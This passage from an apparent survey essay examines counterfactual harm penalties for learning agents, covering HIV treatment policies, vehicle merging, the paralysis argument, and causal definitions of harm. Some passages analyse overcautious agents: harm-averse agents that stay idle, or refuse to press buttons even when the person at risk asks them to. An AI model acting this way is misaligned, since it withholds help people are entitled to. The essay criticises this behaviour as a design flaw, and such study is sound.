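C is a constant, and α is larger when near-ties between the best treatment and the next best are rarer. With α = 1, reducing the regret bound to a quarter of its value halves the bound on harm.

This keeps the learned policy's harm close to that of the best policy for the chosen penalty, but if β is low, even the best policy may harm many patients. The proof also assumes that the estimated harm rates are close to the true ones, which more data can't ensure if the assumed correlation is wrong. The theorem covers value functions that are linear in a fixed set of features, but the experiments used a small neural network.

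### Results for HIV treatment

The records of the 8,916 simulated HIV patients mentioned earlier cover 60 months of treatment, with four groups of drug combinations to choose from each month. A policy trained only to maximise outcomes had an estimated outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. The treatment policy in the records, with its harm rate of 38 per cent, scored only 3.35. The harm-averse policies came out as follows:

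| Assumed correlation | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.32, harm 12.2% | 5.11, harm 8.1% | 5.10, harm 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.32, harm 12.6% | 5.09, harm 10.9% | 4.90, harm 6.5% |
| 1 | 5.70, harm 13.0% | 5.25, harm 11.3% | 5.07, harm 7.7% |

At β = 5 and a correlation of zero, the policy lowered the outcome score by 16 per cent and cut harm by 70 per cent. Li and colleagues call a reduction of about 70 per cent typical for penalties above 3, but at the other two correlations harm fell by just under 60 per cent when β = 5. They did not test negative correlations, where something that makes a patient do well on one drug makes them do badly on another.

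A more serious weakness of the sensitivity test is that the comparison policies' harm rates are identical for all three correlations, although the formula makes harm depend on the correlation. Those rates seem to have been calculated once and reused. If so, some of the reductions compare figures based on different assumptions.

The harm figures are also estimates from the same formula used to penalise harm in training, so they can't confirm that the formula was right. To estimate a new policy's results, Li and colleagues use only the months when the recorded treatment matched the policy's choice, and give more weight to months when that treatment was rarer for patients in the same state. This corrects for that month's choice, but not for how the policy's earlier choices would have changed the patient's condition by then.

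In simulations with known outcomes, a small penalty worked very well. With β = 0.1 in the simpler of two settings, average harm fell from 0.126 to 0.070 while the outcome fell by less than 2 per cent. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, far below the 1.55 achieved by choosing treatments at random, and left average harm unchanged at 0.043. Average harm may have stayed the same because the penalty applied to how often harm occurred, not to its size.

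### Looking ahead or learning from records

The harm constraint for vehicles follows two courses of events forward, so it can detect a crash several seconds after the mistake that caused it. The method for patients compares outcomes only within the same month, so, like a penalty on immediate rewards, it can miss delayed harm. It also discounts the future harm it does count. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Li and colleagues used, harm two years away counts about 8 per cent as much as harm today.

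Looking ahead requires a simulator whose noise the program can replay, and a default policy good enough to serve as a standard. Vaskov and colleagues designed their default policies by hand, though they suggest one could also learn them from demonstrations. In medicine, a simulator would rest on assumptions about how each patient would have fared on another treatment. One way to allow for doubt about these assumptions is to choose the policy with the best worst-case reward, as Lally and colleagues do.

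The methods also differ in how much harm they allow. The vehicle constraint allows none, which is reasonable when the agent can always brake. Hardly any useful drug meets that standard, so applying it in a hospital would rule out almost everything except the default treatment. Li and colleagues instead penalize harm. They show that the best policy for a given penalty is also the best among all policies that do no more harm than it does, so a hospital could equally well start by setting a limit on harm.

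*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) replaces the simulator's replay with a learned forecast. It trains groups of vehicles to merge from a ramp into traffic that includes simulated human drivers. For each action a vehicle might take, a generative model produces eight possible futures of five steps each, using the same random numbers for every action. The action's risk to another vehicle is the average penalty in the two worst futures. Training then requires larger risk reductions from vehicles whose actions were riskier than those of a safe reference policy. It calculates the excess risk to each affected vehicle separately before adding up the results, so protecting one driver doesn't offset endangering another.

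In dense traffic, vehicles using this method merged successfully 31 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for the best alternative, and the method reduced crashes by 56 per cent. In light traffic, it reduced crashes by 14 per cent. These results are for the whole system, which also rewards vehicles for helping one another. The calculation is less counterfactual than its shared random numbers suggest, because it works out the risk of each action separately before subtracting one from the other. It can therefore rate an action as harmless when that action causes accidents in some futures and prevents equally bad ones in others.

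This method calculates the reference policy from the agent's current policy, by multiplying the probability of each action by e to the power of minus its risk and then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a risky action has a risk of 3 and a safe one has none. If the agent chooses each half the time, the reference policy takes the risky action about 5 per cent of the time, and taking it counts as 2.9 units of excess risk. If the agent takes the risky action 99 per cent of the time, the reference policy takes it 83 per cent of the time, and the same action counts as 0.5 units. The method therefore gives a habitually reckless driver a weaker correction for the same manoeuvre, much as actualism excuses people with bad characters.

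### Methods without a replay

An agent can deal with unavoidable violations without comparing itself to a default policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) divides states by whether any policy could keep the agent within the limit from then on. The agent maximises reward within the limit in states where this is possible, and keeps future violations as small as possible in the rest. This is stricter than the braking standard when a violation is unavoidable, since a skidding car must do the best it can, not just as well as a car that brakes. The learner has to estimate which states allow it to stay within the limit, and a mistake could make it give up on safety too early or sacrifice reward needlessly.

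Other work avoids choosing a correlation, though only for single decisions. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) looks for changes to an existing policy that improve average welfare while keeping worst-case harm below a limit. Under certain conditions, the best plan ranks groups of patients by a priority score and moves each chosen group directly to its best treatment. Applied to the I-SPY2 breast cancer trial, the approach sometimes led to different conclusions about which treatments deserved less priority in further testing. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) seeks a safety guarantee for individuals that holds for any data distribution. It warns that a rule which maximises average welfare could harm 40 per cent of the people it treats. Over many steps, either approach would also have to account for how each treatment changes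 the patient's later condition.

If people can list the harmful actions in advance, an agent can learn to avoid them without counterfactuals. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026, who are not the researchers from the HIV study) trains language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Fixed rules check each command and penalise destructive ones, such as deleting a database. The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt on a benchmark of such tasks. The model completed only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. The rules also don't check whether anyone is worse off, so they would penalise deleting worthless files and miss any harm that nobody had listed.

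When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing tasks and kept only a penalty, the agents stopped completing any tasks. A penalty on counterfactual harm would have a similar effect on its own, because an agent that always follows the default policy does no harm by that measure. The rover, for example, would brake and stay where it was.

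## Harm from remote and unforeseeable effects

If MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) are right, many people's moral beliefs commit them to behaving like that rover. In *The Paralysis Argument*, they argue that common views about harm, combined with some facts about biology and traffic, imply that we should do as little as possible. They find this conclusion absurd and take it as a reason to revise those views.

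The argument starts with how easily small acts change who is born. If your parents had conceived at a slightly different moment, a different sperm would probably have fertilised the egg, and you wouldn't exist. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road, and some of them may conceive a child that day. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has slightly altered about 700,000 days of other people's lives. One drive may not directly alter that many days, but changing someone's day also slightly alters their later days.

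The new person will then affect others. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred will be in a fatal one. The trip to the supermarket will therefore cause some deaths and prevent others. As the changes spread, there may be thousands of each.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare the unforeseeable effects of everyday actions to rolling a pair of magic dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, and depending on the result, someone is either saved or killed. Most people who believe in moral constraints on harm would say that you shouldn't roll. But then it's hard to see why you may drive to the supermarket, since the remote effects of driving there could also save or kill someone.

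### The asymmetries behind the argument

The argument relies on two widely held principles: doing harm is worse than allowing it, and reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. Suppose you are driving to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must stop. The first principle alone can't explain this, because driving on would actively save the five as well as actively harm the one. The explanation also requires that harm outweigh benefit even when the agent actively brings about both.

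The argument also requires that actively benefiting people is no better than allowing them to benefit, or at least not better by enough to offset the extra weight of doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen defend this with a case in which you can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the five be saved.

In an example with invented weights, a harm counts as −3 if you do it and −1 if you allow it, and a benefit counts as +1 either way. Harm and benefit are equally likely.

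| | If harm results | If benefit results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The same calculation applies to every remote effect. MacAskill and Mogensen think there are so many of these effects that they outweigh anything you can foresee. They think this holds even when you save a child's life, because the rest of the child's life and the lives of all the child's descendants will have remote effects too.

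### The expected harm of remote effects

MacAskill and Mogensen don't use the harm formula of Richens and colleagues, but it gives a similar result. Suppose a remote person's welfare will be Y if the agent acts and Y_D if it takes the default action. Let these be independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The difference Y_D − Y is then normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√2, so

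expected harm = E[max{0, Y_D − Y}] = σ ÷ √π ≈ 0.56σ

The expected harm and the expected benefit to each person are both 0.56σ, so the expected net effect on that person is zero. For n such people, the expected harm is 0.56nσ. The default action always scores zero for harm, so an agent with harm aversion λ will depart from it only if it gains more than 0.56λnσ by doing so. With a thousand remote people, σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the gain must be more than 56.

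This depends heavily on the draws being independent. If they have a correlation of ρ, the expected harm is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so even a correlation of 0.99 leaves a tenth of the harm. Almost everyone's life tomorrow will go the same way whether or not you drive to the shop, so the correlation is close to 1 and the harm is tiny. Independence is a more reasonable assumption a few generations from now.

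The formula favours the default, whether or not the default is inaction. If the default is to go shopping as usual, staying at home does 0.56σ of harm to each remote person. A medical program whose default is standard care would stick to standard care.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) criticise a closely related attitude, aversion to risk in the difference one makes compared with doing nothing. A harm-averse agent has a form of this attitude, since it gives a weight of 1 + λ to making people worse off and 1 to making them better off. They show that such preferences can violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some.

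The example above shows this if we change it so that acting raises a remote person's average welfare by g and leaves the spread unchanged. The person is then more likely to reach any given level of welfare if the agent acts. An agent with λ = 1 still refuses to act for the person's sake unless g is at least 0.39σ.

Greaves and colleagues also argue that people with these preferences can collectively defeat their own cause. If a thousand agents with λ = 0.5 could each take the gamble from the fuse example on behalf of a community, with equal chances of losing 10 and gaining 12, they would all refuse. If they all accepted and the gambles were independent, the community would have a 99.8 per cent chance of a net gain. A single agent that faces the gamble a thousand times makes the same mistake if it judges each step separately.

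Greaves and colleagues conclude only that these preferences can't express benevolence, and they leave room for other moral considerations. Someone who believes in constraints on harm could accept this, since a constraint isn't meant to promote the good.

### Whether sitting still avoids doing harm

The paralysis argument assumes that if you sit still, you merely allow what happens later. But what happens later also depends on your sitting still. On Jonathan Bennett's theory, you make something happen if explaining it requires mentioning a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Sitting still rules out nearly all of them. You would then be making the future happen whether you moved or sat still, so its remote harms would give you no reason to sit still.

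MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole course of history can depend on your staying still even if no particular event in it does. They also question Bennett's theory, using a case adapted from Warren Quinn. Henry is holding a net that will catch five falling people if he keeps it perfectly still. If he doesn't move, dust will also settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. It seems permissible for Henry to stay still, which suggests that he would not be killing Bill in the ordinary sense.

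Sometimes, though, staying still does seem to be killing rather than letting die, as when an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know what distinguishes this case, and they aren't totally confident that the argument recommends immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it recommends something almost as bad, such as never planning and giving in to every impulse.

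That admission seems to deserve more weight than they give it. The argument needs at least one option whose remote effects count mainly as allowed, and it's far from clear that one exists. Even someone who stops moving today has already set many remote harms in motion. *Letting Climate Change* discusses cases of "letting oneself do harm", in which an agent's earlier act will cause harm unless the agent intervenes. It classes these cases as an unusual kind of allowing, but holds that the agent's part in causing the harm also matters.

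The corresponding change for an agent that uses the harm formula is to stop treating one option as the default. *Better difference-making views* suggests that the agent could treat every option as a baseline. If acting and not acting each do 0.56σ of expected harm compared with the other, remote effects no longer favour either. However, the choice between two options can then depend on whether a third is available. Comparing options only in pairs avoids this problem but, according to Greaves and colleagues, can lead to cycles when combined with risk aversion.

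### Leaving out some remote harms

Most remote harms come about through other people's choices, so one might say that the driver who causes a crash fifty years from now does the harm and you don't. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. If the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale. Selling still seems wrong, even though the dictator will be the one using the weapons. An agent that ignored harm passing through other people's choices would see nothing wrong with the sale. An agent that used counterfactual harm with refusal as its default wouldn't either, because the victims would have been no better off if it had refused.

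Excluding long and obscure causal chains doesn't help either. A stage magician's box might contain millions of mechanisms that nobody understands, but if you know that pressing its button will leave a person in the front row dead, pressing it is killing.

James Lenman proposes that we should ordinarily disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that "foresee" can't mean "know for certain", because that would permit reckless risks. If it means that the probability is above some threshold, an agent could ignore a risk just below that threshold, whether the risk is of killing one person or a million. They conclude that an agent should weigh the probability of a harm together with its size, as they already do in their argument.

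Another way to draw the line is to count a harm only if the act makes it more likely. A commenter on *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* illustrates this with recent floods in Lisbon. Almost any change to the past would have led to different rain, but we say that carbon emissions caused the floods because they made such extreme weather more likely. On this approach, the chance of killing a million people counts, while the drive to the supermarket doesn't, because it makes no particular kind of harm more likely than staying at home would.

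### Prospects or outcomes

*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) defends a reply of this kind. If an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Your drive is as likely to save any given future person as to kill them, so it doesn't worsen their prospects.

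An agent could adopt a similar standard by averaging before it leaves out the gains:

harm to prospects = max{0, E[U | default] − E[U | action]}

This measure never exceeds the expected counterfactual harm, and it is zero for the remote effects described above. But like the long-run advantage of an action, it does not show harm to individuals, so the agent could no longer distinguish between the two treatments with the same survival rate.

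MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use the ambulance. Others may well not share that intuition, since the ambulance would make every resident safer.

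The reply has more trouble when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Kowalczyk argues this in *People in Suitcases* (2023), with cases that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog sets out in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026). Three people are locked in suitcases, two on a railway track and one on a footbridge above it. A trolley will kill the two on the track unless you push the third suitcase off the bridge, which will kill the person inside. You don't know who is where. Pushing lowers each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, so it harms nobody's prospects.

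Now suppose the suitcases open before you act. You can see that the person on the bridge is safe and that pushing will kill them. With λ = 2, the agent's verdict changes as follows:

| | Expected gain in lives | Harm to prospects | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcases closed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suitcases open | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the suitcase takes an hour to push and opens halfway through, the agent will start and then stop, which frightens the person inside and helps no one. An agent that foresees this could refuse to start. But suppose the agent can instead pull a lever, either at noon, while the suitcases are closed, or at one o'clock, after they open. Pulling it at noon will make the survivors listen to an hour of screaming. The agent knows it won't pull the lever at one, so it pulls it at noon, although pulling it at one would be better for everyone.

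The agent could also make a plan at noon and stick to it. Then whether it may kill someone it can see depends on what it knew earlier, and there is no obvious limit to how far back to go. Long ago, it might have been in everyone's interest for the agent to commit to killing one person whenever that would save two. A commenter on *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* points out that, oddly, agents who judge by prospects may also try to avoid finding out whom they will harm.

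Judging actions by their outcomes avoids these reversals but has its own problem. In a case from *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016), also described by Bentham's Bulldog, each of three buttons lowers one person's risk of death from two thirds to one third and affects nobody else. It seems clear that you should press each button. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the suitcase off the bridge. Whoever was on the bridge dies and the other two live.

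An agent that uses expected counterfactual harm is at least consistent here. For each button, the expected gain is one third of a life and the expected harm is also one third of a life, because the person might have been on the bridge. With λ = 2, each button is worth −1/3 and all three together are worth −1. So the agent refuses to press any of them, even when only one person is at risk and that person would beg it to press them.

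Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes a similar split among philosophers who judge moral principles by the objections individuals could raise to them. Some judge by people's prospects, which gives moral importance to seemingly irrelevant information about who someone is. Others judge by outcomes, which gives counterintuitive results about practices that impose risks on society.

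Judging by prospects seems better for effects that really are unforeseeable. The reversals happen when the agent learns who will be harmed while it can still change course, and nobody learns that about the remote effects of a drive to the supermarket. This doesn't settle which standard to use for a drug if doctors might one day be able to identify its victims.

### Distant people

The harm formula excludes anyone who would not have existed under the default, because there is nothing to compare their welfare with. So if an act eventually changes the identity of everyone alive, the total harm stops growing.

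MacAskill and Mogensen think an action takes hundreds or thousands of years to change the identities of everyone alive, and that most of the people run over in the meantime by drivers who exist because of the action would have existed anyway. They also point out that many philosophers who believe in constraints reject the counterfactual account of harm, but that doesn't help an agent whose penalty is based on that account.

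Discounting later harm limits the total as well. If an act affects the same number of remote people every year, a yearly discount factor of 0.99 limits the total to 100 years' worth of undiscounted harm. That could still be enough to prevent the agent from acting. The discount would also apply equally to damage the agent could foresee, such as a leak from buried waste.

Floris (2026) offers a moral reason for giving distant people less weight. On this view, they already have moral status as rights holders, but their rights are less stringent than those of people alive now. An agent could reflect this with a lower λ for distant people, but any λ above zero would still produce paralysis if there were enough of them.

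### Weakening the constraint

Setting λ to 0 would stop remote effects that are zero on average from influencing the agent, but it would also remove harm aversion altogether.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) considers a narrower change based on the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm. If the constraint covers only harm that is part of an agent's aim or a means to it, driving to the supermarket is permissible, because the deaths it causes are neither. Foreseen harm would still count, but at its ordinary weight. However, running over the person on the narrow path to save five would also be permissible, since that death isn't a means to saving anyone. The post acknowledges that most people who believe in constraints would want to forbid this.

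It also suggests that our intuitions depend mainly on how noticeable a victim is. That would explain why a constraint against killing unknown people in the distant future seems absurd, but noticeability would be a poor reason to protect the person on the path.

*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* questions how strong the asymmetry between harm and benefit is. Like driving to the supermarket, having a child leads to countless unpredictable harms and benefits. An asymmetry strong enough to forbid the drive should also forbid having children, a conclusion that most philosophers who believe in constraints have considered and rejected. According to the post, however, this doesn't show where the paralysis argument goes wrong.

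It suggests that the benefits people receive in life may far outnumber the harms. That may be true of a new person's life as a whole, but it helps less with traffic deaths, since an act can be expected to prevent about as many of them as it causes. Another suggestion relies on a case in which you cut off a driver called Eric, not knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. The robbery happens a few minutes later than it would have, and you clearly haven't harmed the victims. This works well if the same people are robbed either way. But if the delay means that a different customer is shot, that customer is worse off because of you, and explaining why you did nothing wrong requires something like Unruh's reply.

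### Living for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way to avoid their argument's conclusion. The argument weighs foreseeable near-term benefits against much larger remote effects, so it doesn't apply to acts meant to improve the distant future. For example, someone who works to prevent human extinction might expect remote benefits large enough to outweigh the remote harms.

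This would permit only acts with such a purpose. *The Paralysis Argument* puts it this way: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". The paper accepts that few of its opponents will welcome this, but points out that consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, is similarly demanding. The abstract of the later journal version still describes the most promising response as a highly demanding morality with a long-term focus.

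*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* argues that this fails under the argument's own premises. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a future with astronomical amounts of suffering more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, even a small increase in that risk could outweigh a large increase in the chance of a good future.

The harm formula supports the same conclusion. With λ = 1 and independent outcomes, an act has to raise the average welfare of remote people by 0.39 standard deviations before its benefits to them outweigh the penalty. Almost nothing one person does could raise average welfare that much across everyone it affects. The formula can't properly assess the prevention of extinction, though, because most of the people who would benefit wouldn't otherwise exist.

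## Which of the agent's own steps did the harm

Even when an agent has clearly harmed someone, it can be hard to tell which of its steps caused the harm. Under the obvious test, a step is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This test works well when the harm depends on a single step, but it can fail within a sequence. In the invented cases below, a medical program damages a patient's kidneys, which lowers the patient's welfare by 10 units. The default is to give no drug.

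Suppose the program gives drug A on Monday and drug B on Tuesday. Either drug alone would ruin the patient's kidneys by Friday, and both together do no more damage than one. If the program had skipped either drug, the patient would still have lost 10 units because of the other. Each step therefore has a harm of zero, although the two together have a harm of 10, which philosophers call overdetermination.

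In a case of preemption, an early step prevents a later one that would have had the same result. The program gives drug A on Monday and skips drug B on Tuesday because the patient is already on drug A. Had it not given drug A, it would have given drug B, which would have done the same damage. Monday's dose therefore again has a harm of zero, and the program gave nothing on Tuesday that could have done the damage.

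Now suppose a drug damages the kidneys only once the total reaches 50 milligrams, and the program gives 1 milligram a day for 60 days. Leaving out any one dose would have made no difference, so every dose has a harm of zero. If the program had stopped after 50 doses, leaving out any one of them would have prevented the damage. Each dose would then have a harm of 10, for a total of 500, although the patient lost only 10.

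If we add the agent's steps one at a time and assume that the default policy takes over after each, the total comes out right. This method assigns all 10 units to Monday's dose in both two-drug cases, and to the 50th dose in the threshold case. That may be good enough for training, because once the agent stops giving drug A, the whole loss is assigned to drug B, and the agent learns to avoid that too. But the method explains poorly what went wrong, since the 50th dose was no different from the 49 before it.

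In some cases, no single step does noticeable harm. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer faces a similar problem alone. He wears a device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Each week he can earn $10,000 by turning it up one setting, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every turn looks like a gain. Yet at the end he would gladly return the $10 million to be free of the pain.

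If a single number measures how well off he is at each setting, some of the turns must harm him whether or not he notices. If the final pain is as bad as losing $30 million, each of the thousand turns adds, on average, pain as bad as losing $30,000, which is three times what he receives per turn. Someone who insists that no turn makes him worse off has to deny that such a number exists, and then the harms of the turns can't be added up. Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

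### Responses to preemption

Preemption is a standard objection to the counterfactual comparative account of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes an example by Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

Bradley responds that we should abandon the concept of harm, which he calls a "Frankensteinian jumble", and replace it with better-behaved notions. A designer could follow this advice by having an agent maximise people's expected welfare. But such an agent would be indifferent between the two treatments with the same survival rate, even though one of them kills patients who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who thinks that difference matters still needs something like the concept of harm.

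Neil Feit keeps the counterfactual comparison but applies it to several events at once. On his account, neither drug harms the patient by itself, but the two together do, because the kidneys would have survived if the program had given neither. This seems right for overdetermination. It is harder to apply to preemption within one agent's sequence, because the program never gave drug B, so there is no second dose to include. The comparison would have to include something that did exist, such as the program's readiness to give drug B.

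On a causal account, an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. In Elizabeth Harman's version, these states include pain, disease, disability and death. Drug A caused the kidney damage, so it did harm, whatever the program would have done on Tuesday. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings does harm, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

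Other versions avoid the list by calling a state a harm if the person would have been better off without it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object to these with the case of Barney, who has a painful disease. On Monday he takes pill A. On Tuesday he skips pill B because he wrongly believes that pill A works best alone, and he ends up partly cured. Taking both pills would have cured him completely, while without pill A nothing could have helped.

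Taking pill A surely didn't harm Barney. But it caused him to be only partly cured, and Carlson and his co-authors argue that if he hadn't been only partly cured, he would have been fully cured. These accounts therefore imply that pill A harmed him. According to Carlson and his co-authors, the same objection applies to a version by Bontly that names an explicit alternative to both the act and its result.

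### A test for actual causes

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* builds on Bontly's version but uses a formal definition of causation, the modified Halpern-Pearl test. It applies to a structural causal model whose noise values are known. Taking step x rather than x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ if:

1. The agent took step x, and outcome o occurred.
2. Replacing x with x′ would have led to o′, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
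3. No smaller part of x meets both conditions. (This matters when x combines several steps.)

If one holds nothing fixed, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test. Holding other variables fixed handles cases of preemption. The program did not give drug B. If one holds that fixed and removes drug A, the kidneys survive, so drug A is an actual cause of the damage. Likewise, if one holds fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

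A cause of a bad outcome counts as harm only if it meets two further conditions. The person must end up below a default level of utility d, and the alternative outcome o′ must be better for them than o. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into an amount:

harm = max{0, min{d, u(o′)} − u(o)}

where u is the person's utility. If several alternatives meet the conditions, one uses the alternative that gives the largest figure.

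The definition gives the right result for the pills. The alternative to taking pill A was not taking it, which would have left Barney uncured, so taking it did no harm. The alternative to leaving out pill B on Tuesday was taking it, so leaving it out did harm him if the default is full health.

For the two drugs, let healthy kidneys have a utility of 0, which is also the default, and damaged kidneys a utility of −10. Taking away drug A alone does not save the kidneys, because the program also gave drug B, but taking away both drugs does. The pair is therefore an actual cause with a harm of 10, and each drug is only "part of a cause". This is close to Feit's view. With 60 doses, any 11 form a cause, because taking them away leaves only 49 milligrams.

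The result depends on how much detail the model includes. If drug A had already destroyed the kidneys by Monday night, drug B had nothing left to damage. The modeller can then add a variable for whether drug B did the damage and hold it at "no". With that variable fixed, removing drug A saves the kidneys, so drug A alone is the cause. Adding this kind of detail will resolve many apparent ties between steps when the modeller knows the order in which the damage occurred.

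The definition does not divide harm among causes. With exactly 50 doses, each dose is a cause of the full loss, and the harms still add up to 500.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* also separates harm from strict harm. An autonomous car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, is hurt, but much less than he would have been if the cars had collided. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, swerving caused Bob to be hurt rather than unhurt, so it harmed him. But it was not strictly harmful compared with doing nothing, which would have left him worse off. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he would have avoided both the fence and the other car. If he is right, swerving was strictly harmful compared with alerting him, so the verdict depends on which options the modeller includes.

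### Objections to the causal definition

Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by ignoring some effects of the default action. To assess a theft that prevented a second theft, they compare it with a case where the first thief doesn't steal and the second thief still stays away. They call the result path-specific harm.

In one example from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots a captive Bob because he would otherwise be tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal model, but intuitively the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. Richens and colleagues get these verdicts by counting only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that choosing which causal paths to count gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result, but its own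 default utility gives the modeller a similar freedom.

In the strongest counterexample that Richens and colleagues give to the causal definition, a soldier is drowning. If his officer swims out to save him, an enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier. If the officer stays on the bank, a second sharpshooter will kill the soldier instead. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. The officer could not have saved him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction is an actual cause of the death and counts as harm. Requiring strict harm doesn't help, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had tried to save him.

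This problem is serious because the feature that causes it is also the one that solves preemption. In both cases the test relies on a good outcome that could not have happened. The cases seem to differ because drug A did the damage itself while the officer only failed to prevent a death, and the test alone does not capture that difference.

Another objection is that the definition misses harm that a later benefit cancels. Bob has $1, Alice steals K dollars from him using his credit card, and Eve then gives him K dollars. If the default is that Bob has $1, he ends up no worse off than the default, so the definition implies that Alice did no harm. To get a harm of K, the default would have to be at least 1 + K dollars, and the only reason to choose that default is that it gives the right answer. Like whole-course harm, the definition also implies that an agent that steals money and pays it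 back has done no harm.

The two sides also disagree about the two treatments with the same survival rate. Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, whereas Richens and colleagues get 0 and 10 per cent respectively. The 16 per cent are patients who die on treatment 1 and would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that doctors normally measure a drug's harms against no treatment, and would call treatment 1 less effective for these patients rather than harmful. Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a doctor does no harm by leaving every patient untreated.

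Richens and colleagues argue that the definition is impractical for most machine learning. Checking for an actual cause can mean trying every set of variables one might hold fixed. There are about a billion such sets with 30 other variables, and more than 10³⁶ with 120. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether a step did harm is DP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

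They do not expect this to be a major obstacle, because many models have few variables and symmetry can simplify larger ones. In the threshold case, for example, the doses are identical, so one only has to count them. They add that the but-for test is much faster and often sufficient. However, that test is little help with overdetermination or preemption, and the steps of a program that does varied work lack the symmetry of identical doses.

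### Credit assignment

Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty, the credit assignment problem. When a reward arrives after many actions, the learner has to work out which of them led to it. Counterfactual methods compare the result of an action with what the agent would have achieved on average by choosing differently at that moment. COMA does this for teams by varying one agent's action while keeping the others' fixed. Mesnard and colleagues' counterfactual credit assignment also uses later events to separate an action's effect from luck.

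These scores are useful for learning but can be a poor measure of harm, because they compare an action with the agent's own usual behaviour. A program that always gives drug A gets a score of zero for giving it.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) assigns a reward to each step in a language-model agent's failed attempt at a task and takes the step with the lowest reward as the decisive error.

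### Finding the decisive error

Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution". *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error causes the system to fail. The problem of picking out one step is the same when an agent harms people, although the work concerns failed tasks and an agent can harm someone while completing its task perfectly.

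The first benchmark for identifying which step caused a failure was Who&When, from 2025. It has 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, and human experts marked one decisive step in each. The best method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than guessing.

*AgenTracer* soon improved on this. It replayed failed runs with corrected steps, inserted faults into other runs, and trained a small model on the results. On Who&When, this model beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18 per cent.

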